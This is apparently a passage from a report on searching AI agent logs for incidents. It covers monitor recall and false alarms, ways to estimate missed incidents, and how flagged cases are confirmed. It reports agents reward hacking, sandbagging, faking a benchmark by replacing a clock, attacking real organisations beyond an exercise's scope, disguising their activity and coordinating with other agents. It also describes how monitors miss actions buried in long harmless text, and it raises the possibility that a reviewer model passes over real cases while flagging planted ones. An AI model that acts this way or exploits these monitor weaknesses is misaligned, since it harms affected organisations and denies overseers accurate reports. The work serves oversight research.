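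The monitors read each transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated for context, and scored it from 0 to 10. METR measured how well the scores separated bad runs from harmless ones. Its main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

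Even with scores this high, a monitor may raise too many false alarms at the recall a search requires. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because that was roughly what its staff could check during an evaluation. In the worked example, where a model reviews 2 million transcripts, 5% would mean about 100,000 false alarms instead of the assumed 2,000. METR says monitors need significant improvement for uses where people can accept very few false positives.

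MALT is too small to test whether a reviewer's false alarm rate is low enough for a large search. A reviewer with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about one of the 1,014 checked harmless runs, and a reviewer that flagged none of them could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. Adding the unchecked runs doesn't help, because METR expects about 6% of their labels to be wrong. Scored against those labels, a perfect reviewer would appear to have a false alarm rate of about 6%.

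The recall figures are uncertain too. With about 100 cases of reward hacking, true recall could be roughly 79% to 92% from sampling error alone. METR found these cases through unusual scores, automated classification and searches for words such as "cheating" and "exploit". The set leaves out runs that none of these methods could find, so recall on all reward hacking is probably lower. In its own evaluations, METR noticed that its monitors had missed a few obvious cases that it found by other means.

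In one case that a monitor missed in MALT, an agent had to make a program run faster and replaced the clock so that the measured time would shrink by a factor of 1,000. The agent described the trick in a code comment. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A specific, confident explanation therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer read the relevant lines.

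Lowering the threshold would not have caught that run. METR found that monitors rarely used the scores between 0 and 10, although GPT-5, the best of them, did better. When nearly every score is 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 7 to 3 changes little, and an incident scored 0 is missed at any threshold above 0.

METR's main results also come from an easier task than a real search, because monitors had to separate one kind of misconduct from entirely harmless runs. When METR included runs with other kinds of misconduct, false alarms increased, especially for reward hacking. Real logs contain plenty of minor misbehaviour, which could cause many false alarms in a search for severe incidents.

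Monitors miss some kinds of behaviour almost completely. *Using chunked monitoring to detect deception* compared a monitor that read transcripts in pieces with one that read them whole. Its categories share names with some of MALT's. Neither monitor caught any of the 53 runs labelled as reasoning about the task or any of the 17 labelled as giving up. Such runs may involve no misconduct, so missing them matters less than missing a break-in. But average recall across many kinds of behaviour can hide one with zero recall.

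### Real misconduct and long transcripts

Anthropic's April update includes a small test on real misconduct. The company collected seven internal transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk and ran two versions of its offline monitor on them. One version answered at once, while the other reasoned before answering. Both could see the agent's own reasoning. The same update gives results for staged cases:

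| Test material | Origin | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless or risky internal runs | Natural | 6 of 7 flagged | 5 of 7 flagged |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour | Staged | 92% | 100% |
| MonitorBench Hard, a set of 20 difficult cases | Staged | 90% | 87% |
| The same, after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity | Staged | 68% | 63% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | Staged | 5% | 32% |
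| Ordinary internal traffic (lower is better) | Natural | 0.3% | 1% |

The monitors did worse on real cases than on synthetic ones, as one would expect if synthetic misconduct is more obvious. But seven real cases are too few to establish this, since catching five of seven is consistent with a true recall of anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Anthropic says that people had often flagged such cases independently of the monitor, so the monitor may have helped find some of them. Including those cases would inflate its measured recall.

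In the real cases, some incidents were also lost after the first stage had flagged them. On two occasions, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both, but the second stage did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic thinks the second stage dropped them because it emphasises catastrophic risks, but Anthropic would have liked to see these cases too. The second stage discards 95% of the first stage's flags, and Anthropic regularly changes its filters without measuring the effect on recall. A high first-stage flag rate on known incidents is therefore weak evidence of how many would reach a person.

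Harmless text alone caused the fall from 90% to 5%, as nobody disguised the dangerous actions. Anthropic points out that this test is less like its actual monitoring, which reads a long transcript many times during the run, so a dangerous action is usually near the end of what the monitor sees. A search of old logs that submits each transcript whole lacks this advantage.

*Classifier Context Rot* measured the same problem in three 2026 models (Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1), using staged runs in which a coding agent takes a subtly dangerous action. The models missed these actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when they appeared alone.

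*Classifier Context Rot* found that obvious attacks also became harder to find in the longer transcripts, where none of the three models caught all of them. The models did worst when the attack was in the middle. Giving them more room to reason usually improved recall, but Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra room. Periodically reminding the models of their task also recovered part of the lost performance.

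Short test transcripts weaken many published measurements of monitors. According to the abstract of *Classifier Context Rot*, as PulseAugur reproduces it, coding-agent transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier test sets rarely contain any longer than 100,000. A monitor's recall on such a test set may be a poor guide to its recall on runs like those in Anthropic's incidents, which lasted 10 hours or more.

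Length can also produce false alarms. *Paranoid Monitors* lengthened synthetic transcripts of an agent that makes bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors on average gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Changing the alert threshold can't fix this, because lowering it flags harmless runs faster than malicious ones.

Transcript length doesn't explain every miss, so cutting transcripts into pieces may not fix them all. In *Using chunked monitoring to detect deception*, recall on runs in which the agent refused its task was poor for short transcripts and better for longer ones, whichever way the monitor read them. Searchers should measure recall separately by length and by type of behaviour. If the longest transcripts also contain the subtlest misconduct, misses caused by subtlety can be mistaken for misses caused by length.

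### Agreement with human labels

Most other studies measure how often a model agrees with people about ordinary runs on test tasks, rather than how many severe incidents it finds. They still help show which judgements models make well.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents stay within their boundaries. Three people labelled each of 200 randomly sampled cases, and the majority label was the standard for judging three model reviewers. The models agreed strongly with people on concrete checks, such as which files an agent had read or whether it had damaged its environment. They had trouble judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track all of its actions through a long log and work out their combined effect. Judging whether an attack stayed within its permitted scope is often hard for the same reason. Searchers can make this easier by asking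 narrower questions, such as whether the agent contacted any address outside a given list.

Gemini 3 Flash was the most reliable reviewer in that study, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In METR's study, GPT-5 was the best and the Claude models did poorly. METR suspects this is because it used the same prompt for every model without tuning it. Rankings like these depend heavily on the prompt and the task, so searchers should run their own comparison before choosing a reviewer.

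Human labels also limit what a study can measure. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by agents that operate phones. Two to four of them judged each run, and any two agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. They settled disagreements by discussion, which probably made the final labels better than any one person's. Whether an agent completed a phone task is a much simpler question than whether it had permission to use a password it found.

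In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people and a set of model reviewers graded 117 agent runs on six aspects of the work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between models and people averaged 0.73 on one part of the data and 0.67 on the other. The paper reports agreement among the people as 0.70 and 0.67. The two measures may not use exactly the same formula, but they suggest that the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

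That level of agreement would be good enough for comparing ordinary runs, but it is much less reassuring for rare incidents. Overall agreement, like overall accuracy, can be high even if the reviewer misses every rare incident.

Cases from ordinary use are slowly becoming easier to collect, and they avoid the artificial feel of staged ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched 8,600 real transcripts for misbehaviour, some of them from a public dataset called SWE-chat. But when a model finds the cases, its recall can't be measured against those cases alone, because they leave out the ones it missed.

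### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches cases that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *m* of incidents, and let *c* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Then

share that both miss = *m*² + *c* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two model reviewers each miss 10% of incidents and their errors are independent, 1% of incidents get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. At a correlation of 1, the figure is 10%, because the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

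Correlated errors matter just as much when reviewers vote. Suppose three reviewers each have a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. If their errors are independent and it takes at least two votes to flag a run, recall rises to about 90% and the false alarm rate falls to about 0.03%. Flagging every run with at least one vote would raise recall to about 99%, but also raise the false alarm rate to about 3%. If all three always make the same mistakes, either rule gives the same 80% recall and 1% false alarm rate as a single reviewer.

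*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) uses reviewers from three model families so that one model's errors don't decide the verdict. None of the reviewers is related to the agents under test, because a model may judge related models too leniently. The study treats disagreement between reviewers as a sign that the agent's behaviour was ambiguous. In a search, the transcripts they disagree on would be good candidates for a closer reading. The study also requires each reviewer to quote the line that supports its verdict. It warns that a weak model may invent a plausible quotation, which a program can catch by searching the transcript for the exact words.

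There is little direct evidence that a reviewer does better when it is unrelated to the agent's model. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use phones, compared reviewers on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini that people had also graded. A Gemini model agreed with the people slightly better than a reviewer from GPT's own family did. With so few runs, this difference could easily be chance, and grading ordinary phone tasks may not reveal much about shared errors on severe misconduct.

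Anthropic used Claude models extensively to grade and monitor Mythos Preview. It thought the models were unlikely to be cooperating to hide misconduct, partly because its researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts. The researchers chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches and other methods that didn't depend on the models' scores, and found few important problems that the models had missed. This is also some evidence that the models don't share large blind spots. But if a transcript takes ten minutes to read, 50 hours covers only 300 transcripts, which is enough to notice a common error but not a rare one.

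Adding a reviewer model from a different company may not help if it reads the same misleading text as the first. Such a reviewer might also have accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated, though Anthropic didn't test one. The available evidence suggests that a second reading without the agent's reasoning is a better-supported way to prevent that mistake than adding another model that sees the same reasoning.

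## Estimating how many incidents a search missed

Searchers can estimate how many incidents they missed by reading unflagged transcripts, planting incidents of their own, or searching again with a different method. These estimates all rest on assumptions that often fail for agent logs. Because incidents are so rare, even a sound estimate can span a very wide range.

### Random samples

Suppose a share *p* of the transcripts in a store contain an incident, and searchers read *n* transcripts chosen at random. Then

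chance of seeing none = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Even a random sample of one million transcripts from the earlier store of 100 million transcripts with 10 incidents has about a 90% chance of containing no incidents. A sample with no incidents is therefore the most likely result whether the store holds 10 incidents or none.

A clean sample does put an upper limit on *p*. If *p* were high enough, a clean sample would be very unlikely, and searchers usually rule out any value that would give it less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

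upper 95% bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This formula is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided that *n* is above 30. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a particular complication can rule out a risk above 3%. A sample of one million transcripts with no incidents rules out a base rate above 3 in a million, so a collection of 100 million could still contain up to 300 incidents.

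The formula also gives the number of transcripts searchers would have to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one incident. With seven known runs in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, that number is about 206 million. This is somewhat too high because the formula assumes that searchers could draw the same transcript twice. If they read a share *f* of the collection without repeats, their chance of missing all seven runs is (1 − *f*)⁷, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 35%, or roughly 167 million transcripts. At one cent per transcript, this would cost about $1.7 million. For a 95% chance of reading one particular run, such as the January run by the early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, they would have to read 95% of the collection.

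This assumes that the reader recognises every incident in the sample. If the reader's recall is *r*, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *r*). If the reader catches half of the incidents it sees, the limit in the example rises from 300 to 600. One of Anthropic's monitors had 5% recall on dangerous actions buried in harmless text, which would raise the limit to 6,000.

The rule of three also leaves out anything the searchers knew before they drew the sample. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including that knowledge through a *prior*, a probability distribution for *p* held before seeing the data. Some standard priors are meant to add no information, but the paper warns that they can give conflicting results when no event has been seen yet. After a clean sample of one million, for instance, a prior that treats every value of *p* as equally likely gives an estimate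 of about 100 incidents in the store, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 50.

Suppose instead that the searchers' earlier experience amounts to one incident in 10 million transcripts. Adding a million transcripts with no incidents makes it one in 11 million, so they would expect about 9 incidents in the store, with an upper bound of about 27. This estimate is much closer to the true 10, but the sample barely affected it, since the searchers would have estimated 10 from their earlier experience alone. If their earlier searches had missed most incidents, the estimate would be far too low and the sample would hardly correct it.

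The paper also warns that cautious upper bounds can distort later calculations. If searchers divide the store into four equal parts and find no incidents in a sample of 250,000 transcripts from each, the upper bound for each part is 300 incidents, and the four bounds add up to 1,200. Treated as a single sample of one million transcripts, the same data give an upper bound of 300 for the whole store.

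### Reading risky groups more often

Searchers usually have some idea of where incidents are likely, so they can read a larger share of those transcripts. They then correct for the uneven reading by dividing each find by its chance of selection:

estimated total = 1/*π*₁ + 1/*π*₂ + … + 1/*π*ₖ

Here *π* is the chance that the sample would include that transcript, and *k* is the number of incidents found. If searchers read one in five transcripts from a group, each incident they find in that group counts as five.

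In this invented example, the searchers divide the store of 100 million into two groups:

| Group | Transcripts | Share read | Incidents found | Each find counts as | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 1 million | 20% | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Everything else | 99 million | 1% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

They read 1.19 million transcripts. If all 10 incidents are in the hacking exercises, the weighted sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one, compared with about 11% for a simple random sample of the same size.

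The estimate of 10 is still rough, with a standard error of about 6, because it rests on two finds at a 20% sampling rate. The zero in the second row is much less certain. By the rule of three, finding no incidents in a sample of 990,000 is consistent with up to 300 incidents in the other 99 million transcripts. A single find there would have raised the total from 10 to 110. Weighted sampling therefore tells searchers more about the groups they already suspect and little about the rest. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, came from routine web-browsing tasks, which most people would have put in the second row.

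The method fails if some transcripts had no chance of selection, or if nobody knows what the chance was. In an agentic search like Anthropic's July review, nobody knows the chance, so searchers can't estimate the total number of incidents from the ones it found.

Even a documented sampling rate can be ambiguous. If the 0.2% rate reported for Anthropic's offline monitor counts whole runs, each incident it caught would represent 500. If it counts single requests, an attack as long as Opus 4.7's would have a roughly 40% chance of being selected, so each one caught would represent only about 2.5. For an attack of that length, the first reading therefore implies about 200 times as many incidents as the second.

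### Sampling what the search discarded

Searchers can also take a random sample of the transcripts they discarded and count the incidents in it, which lawyers call an *elusion test*. The *elusion rate* is the share of discarded transcripts that do contain an incident. If *D* is the number discarded and a sample of *n* is clean, then

upper 95% bound on missed cases ≈ 3*D*/*n*

The first stage of Anthropic's second search discarded about 472 million transcripts. If a random sample of one million of them contained no incidents, the elusion rate would be no more than about 3 in a million, but that would still allow about 1,400 missed cases. Since only seven incident runs were kept, the filter's recall could be as low as 0.5%. Searchers should therefore always convert the elusion rate into a number of missed cases and compare it with the number found.

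Ruling out 10 or more missed cases in that pile would take a sample of about 122 million transcripts with no incidents in it. Checking what the model reviewer discarded is much easier. The reviewer discarded at most 9.2 million transcripts, so finding no incidents in a sample of one million would limit the missed cases there to about 28. That bound is about 50 times tighter than the same amount of reading would give for the first pile, but it covers only the cases the reviewer missed, not those the filter missed.

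Searchers can combine the test with weighted sampling by reading most of the runs that scored just below the threshold and a small share of those that scored zero. This works best when the scores are well spread out. With monitors like METR's, which rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, there would be few borderline runs to read.

A model has to do most of the sample reading. At ten minutes each, one million transcripts would take a person about 167,000 hours. One person could read 2,000 of the reviewer's discards in about two months, but even if none of them contained an incident, there could still be 13,800 missed cases among all the discards. If the same model rereads the sample with the same criteria, it will tend to miss the same incidents again, so the second reading should at least leave out the agent's reasoning.

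### Planted and known cases

A search that finds all of a set of known incidents provides direct evidence of recall. If its true recall were *r*, it would find all *k* of them with probability *r*ᵏ. Ruling out any *r* for which that chance is below 5% gives

lower 95% bound on recall = 0.05^(1/*k*)

The formula covers only perfect results. The table also includes some imperfect ones, calculated from the binomial distribution:

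| Cases found | Lower 95% bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 50 of 50 | 94% |
| 49 of 50 | 91% |
| 45 of 50 | 80% |
| 300 of 300 | 99% |

Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents, which by itself supports a recall of at least 47%. Even this bound is optimistic, because the formula treats the four as a random draw from all incidents, but the people who designed the search already knew what these four looked like.

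Real incidents are too few to test a search properly, so searchers have to plant some:

1. They stage or write incidents of several kinds, using a sealed network so that nothing real is at risk.
2. They give these transcripts realistic labels and lengths, then add them to the ordinary log stores before preselection.
3. They keep the list from everyone who writes patterns, sets criteria or judges flags.
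4. They run the whole search and count how many planted cases reach the final list.

The second step matters because giving a transcript directly to the model reviewer tests only the reviewer. If searchers had planted cases in the set that Anthropic's July review left out, they would have noticed the gap immediately when those cases didn't turn up.

Anthropic has built simulated exercises that recreate parts of the incidents and could supply planted cases. One is a misconfigured hacking exercise that an agent can solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of its attempts, so about 63 runs should yield 50 harmful transcripts. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, so getting the same number would take about 170 runs. Anthropic has also published the original Mythos 5 transcript, which outside searchers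 can use as a known case.

Planted cases are informative only if they resemble the incidents still in the logs. Suppose 40 of the 50 are obvious and 10 are subtle, and the search finds all of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones. Its measured recall is 90%. If half of the real incidents are subtle, though, its recall on those is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

Searchers should therefore report the result separately for each kind of case, because nobody knows the real mixture of kinds. They have no estimate for a kind that nobody thought to plant.

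Staged transcripts may also look artificial. METR's *Notes* summarise a study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor in which investigator agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests. Recent models have become better at telling the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model reviewer might notice the same signs in a planted transcript. It could then flag the transcript because it looks like a test, which would inflate recall, or dismiss it as harmless for the same reason. Splicing a short harmful episode into a real run would probably remove some of these signs if the join is convincing.

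A *red team* invents cases designed to get past a monitor. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Red teaming can show that certain incidents would get through, but not what share of ordinary incidents would, because the attackers choose the hardest cases they can devise.

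### Two independent searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Searchers can use the same method, *capture and recapture*, on incidents. If the first search finds *n*₁ incidents, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, then

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose the first search finds 12 incidents, the second finds 10, and 6 of these appear in both. The second search finds half of the first search's incidents, so its recall is about 50%. Its 10 incidents are then about half of the total, which should be about 20, matching the formula. The two searches find 16 different incidents between them, which leaves about 4 that neither finds.

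This estimate is uncertain because the numbers are small. Correcting for small samples gives a total of about 19 incidents, with a 95% range of roughly 14 to 25. There are at least 16, so the number still missing could be from none to about 9.

The formula also assumes that finding an incident in one search makes it no more or less likely that the other will find it. If both searches tend to miss the same incidents, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 30 incidents, and 10 of them are deletions of internal data that leave no web address in the log. If both searches begin by filtering for web addresses, neither can find those 10. The counts are still 12, 10 and 6, so the estimate is still 20. The searchers would report 4 missed incidents when the true number is 14.

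The formula can also overestimate the total. If one search works best on incidents that the agent's reasoning reveals and the other on incidents visible only in its actions, they will have fewer finds in common than chance would predict. With 2 incidents in common instead of 6, the formula gives a total of 60. Overestimates are probably less common than underestimates for agent logs, because two teams are likely to use similar models and both will easily find the obvious incidents.

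Anthropic's searches show that the formula can mislead. Its July review found 3 incidents, and its second search found 4, including those 3. The formula therefore estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that the searches missed nothing. That estimate is unreliable because the second search was not independent of the first. Its designers already knew about all four incidents. Whenever one search finds everything that another found, the formula returns the larger count.

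To use the method properly, two teams would search the same fixed set of runs and share nothing until both had finished. One might use patterns and a model reviewer, while the other grouped summaries of every run. METR's outside investigation can't serve as a second search for the four published incidents, because its investigators already know about them. It could serve as one for less severe cases that Anthropic has found but not shown to METR.

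The teams also have to match incidents rather than runs. If one team found the first of Opus 4.7's four attacks and the other found the third, comparing runs would show no overlap, even though both teams had found the same incident. Each missed match raises the estimated total.

### Multiplying recall across the stages

Planted cases that go through the whole search measure its overall recall directly. When searchers have only separate measurements for each stage, they can multiply them:

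overall recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × *r*₄

Each figure has to be a *conditional recall*, meaning the share of incidents reaching a stage that also get through it. In this example, 100 incidents enter the first stage:

| Stage | Conditional recall | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| Preselection | 90% | 90 |
| Pattern search | 95% | 85.5 |
| Model review | 80% | 68.4 |
| Confirmation by people | 95% | 65 |

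Together, the stages lose about a third of the incidents, though no single stage looks especially bad. Raising the model reviewer's recall from 80% to 90% would bring overall recall to 73%, while perfecting the pattern search would bring it to only 68%.

Dividing the number of incidents found by overall recall estimates the total. If a search with 65% recall found 4 incidents, the estimated total is about 6, so the search probably missed about 2. The range is again wide. If there had been 10 incidents, a search with that recall would still have found 4 or fewer about 9% of the time.

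A published figure often covers only one of these stages. For example, in the monitoring arrangement that GovAI describes, the model's recall does not reflect incidents that the model flags but human reviewers dismiss.

Multiplying the stages' recall figures can mislead if each was measured separately on the full range of incidents, because those figures aren't conditional on an incident having passed the earlier stages. Suppose the four stages, each tested alone on the same varied set, have recalls of 90%, 95%, 80% and 95%. If each stage misses different incidents, the losses add up to 40% and overall recall is 60%. If the stages all fail on the same hard incidents, the model reviewer's 20% of misses include all the other stages' misses, and overall recall is 80%. The product, 65%, is one possibility between these limits.

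Multiplying cautious bounds creates a different problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism beyond the intended 5% level. Suppose each of the four stages finds 50 of 50 cases that reach it. The lower bound for each is 94%, and multiplying the four bounds gives 79%. But if overall recall is *R*, the chance of four perfect tests is

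*r*₁⁵⁰ × *r*₂⁵⁰ × *r*₃⁵⁰ × *r*₄⁵⁰ = *R*⁵⁰

This equals the chance of a perfect result when the whole search is tested once on 50 cases, so the correct lower bound on overall recall is 94%. The paper warns that decision makers who mix methods may make incoherent comparisons. For example, someone who multiplied the bounds for one search and tested another from end to end could easily choose the worse search.

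### Reports of finding nothing

A search that finds no incidents gives nothing to scale up, since zero divided by any recall is still zero. The recall still determines how much the result means. If there were *N* incidents and the search has recall *R*, then

chance of finding none = (1 − *R*)ᴺ

| Overall recall | If there was 1 incident | If there were 3 | If there were 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% |
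| 65% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |

If a search with 65% recall finds nothing, there are probably fewer than three incidents, but a search with 10% recall could easily miss all of them even if there were 10. The table assumes that the search misses each incident independently. If the same disguise hides every incident, the search is no more likely to find one when there are 10 than when there is only one.

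A report of finding nothing is therefore hard to interpret without a miss rate. For example, METR's initial scan of its own evaluations turned up no hacking of third parties. METR announced this in a note above a post about outsiders who had attacked its systems, and said only that it "currently" had no evidence. The note didn't give the number of runs, the method or the miss rate, so a reader can't tell which row of the table applies.

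As of late November 2026, METR does not seem to have published the fuller update it promised in August. No later title in its lists of updates and research notes matches it. The closest is a September 27 note by Haskins and colleagues at METR about a monitor that blocks dangerous actions during evaluations. The note sets out the claims that would have to hold for the monitor to work, the evidence for each, and the remaining gaps. A similar account of the August scan would answer most of the questions about it. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents. The note or the testimony could mention the scan, even though neither title does.

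The same METR post reports that in March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR didn't notice because its evaluations often use large amounts of computing and produce strange errors, and because it wasn't paying for the credits. People carried out this intrusion, so it isn't direct evidence about METR's agents, but it shows that an organisation can miss a problem for weeks because the signs resemble its normal work.

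METR explained another negative result in that post much more fully. A bug had exposed some sensitive transcripts, and attackers had probed the vulnerable service. METR believes the attackers did not read the transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, exploit it, and locate and download the right files without causing an error message. METR calls this "highly unlikely" and gives no numerical probability, but readers can judge the likelihood themselves because they know what would have had to happen.

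Searchers who find no incidents could estimate how likely they were to have missed some. Suppose they planted 50 break-ins among 40,000 evaluation runs, found 47 of them and found no real ones. Their recall would be at least about 85%. If the runs contained two real break-ins similar to the planted ones, the chance of missing both would be no more than about 2%, but the chance of missing a single one could still be 15%.

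Planted cases can't provide that assurance if the reviewer is deliberately hiding something. METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to study the Hugging Face attack, in which that model had taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no specific lies in its analysis but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage but expects that to change with future models. A reviewer protecting other agents could achieve perfect measured recall by recognising and flagging every planted case while passing over the real ones.

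## Confirming a flagged case, and incidents that other evidence revealed

Before calling a flagged transcript an incident, investigators have to find out whether the target was real, whether anyone had permitted the action, and what effect the action had. Sometimes they first learn of an incident from a network alert or an affected organisation, and then find a transcript that nobody had read.

### From a flag to a confirmed incident

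Suppose a model reviewer scores a run at 9 and cites action 900, in which the agent logged in to a machine at 203.0.113.45 with a password it had found in a file. A person might check the case like this:

1. Read the cited action and enough of the surrounding run to write down what the agent did, to which machine, and at what time.
2. Find out who controlled that address on that day. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so the present owner may be a different customer.
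3. Look for the connection in the network records and compare the time and the amount of data.
4. Compare the machine with the list of permitted systems, and ask the people who set up the task about anything the list doesn't settle.
5. Ask the machine's owner what its own records show and whether it had agreed to a test.
6. Rate the severity, then look for other runs that contacted the same machine or used the same password.

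If the agent may have left a password exposed or a system open to intruders, step 5 should come first so that the owner can fix the problem while the checking continues.

The three kinds of record can disagree:

| Transcript | Network record | Owner's record | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful login | Connection to the address | Login at the same time | Confirmed incident |
| Refused login | Connection to the address | Failed login at the same time | Failed attempt on a real system |
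| Successful login | No outside connection | No login | Practice machine |
| Successful login | Connection to the address | No records kept | Probable incident, effect unknown |
| No login | Connection to the address | Login at the same time | Incomplete or false transcript |

The case in the last row can happen, because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face made their transcripts show one command while the machine ran another. Cases in the fourth row will probably be common in a search of old logs, since many organisations delete their records after a few months. Searchers need a separate verdict for these cases, because filing them as false alarms will discard real incidents that nobody has judged harmless.

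### How AISI got from one alert to 19 actions

AISI's case began with the alert about Tor traffic on the morning of July 28, 2026. The people running the evaluation started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious code change to a public project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

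The transcripts contained the evidence, but nobody had searched them because the evaluation was still under way. The unsanctioned activity had started on July 25, so some of it went unnoticed for three days. AISI says that general security monitoring detected the traffic afterward, and that it had no real-time monitoring specific to this evaluation.

The alert also depended partly on luck. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and an agent that contacted GitHub directly would have looked much like one downloading tools. This agent stood out because it used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

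The alert led staff to one run. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading, and found unsanctioned actions in 10. Outside parties then provided information that the transcripts could not show. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, and helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

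The size of the case depends on what one counts:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 of 122 (8%) |
| Runs by Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%), with 17 actions |
| Runs by GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%), with 2 actions |
| Runs by the other five models | 0 of 44 |
| Behaviours that AISI describes as most significant | 4 |
| Security incidents declared | 1 |

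These figures all describe the same few days. A developer comparing models would want the share of runs, while GitHub would care more about the number of actions on its site. But the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If that agent had not misbehaved, some of the later ones might not have either.

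The choice of unit also affects recall. A search that found 9 of the 10 runs would have a recall of 90% by runs and 100% by incidents. Its recall by actions could be anywhere from 53% to 95%, because the missed run might contain between one and nine of the 19 actions.

Searchers need a written rule to group runs consistently. One workable rule is to join two runs if they acted on the same outside system or if one used something the other left behind, then count each connected group as one incident. That rule would join Opus 4.7's four attacks on the same company. A rule based on causes would go further and merge all four of Anthropic's break-ins, since each began with a misconfigured exercise from the same partner. Either rule is defensible, and readers can regroup the cases themselves if a report gives the numbers of actions, runs and affected organisations.

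### Rating severity

An owner's records can show what damage an agent did. Rating how badly the agent behaved is harder because it depends on what the agent knew when it acted, which reviewers can misjudge on a quick first reading.

Anthropic wrote in July that Claude had attacked real organisations under the "false belief" that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic (2026) said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had said. By then it had restarted the models from points inside the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 carried on even when Anthropic made the environment look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic therefore judged the models'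 conduct more harshly, although it had found no further damage.

Reviewers can avoid some confusion by recording harm, potential harm and conduct separately:

| Case | Harm that occurred | Harm it could have done | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change proposed at AISI | None found | Malicious code in public software | Invented identities, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless |
| Malicious package by Mythos 5 | 15 systems installed it | More installations and stolen credentials | Dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real |
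| False tip to the Philadelphia police | None found | Detectives following an invented lead | Made up a sighting, apparently as sample content |

To combine these columns into a single score, a team would have to decide how much weight to give each one. If it ranked cases by damage alone, for instance, AISI's most serious case would rank next to the police tip. If the columns stay separate, a team with a different purpose can sort the same cases again without rereading them.

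Severity ratings also affect what later searches find. If reviewers rate a case as minor, they may leave it out of the examples they use to write patterns and criteria, and the next search will then be less likely to find similar cases.

### Why a person may pass over a real case

In the staged search described earlier, about one in 220 flags that reach human reviewers is a real incident. A reviewer will correctly reject nearly all of the flags and may then reject a real incident out of habit.

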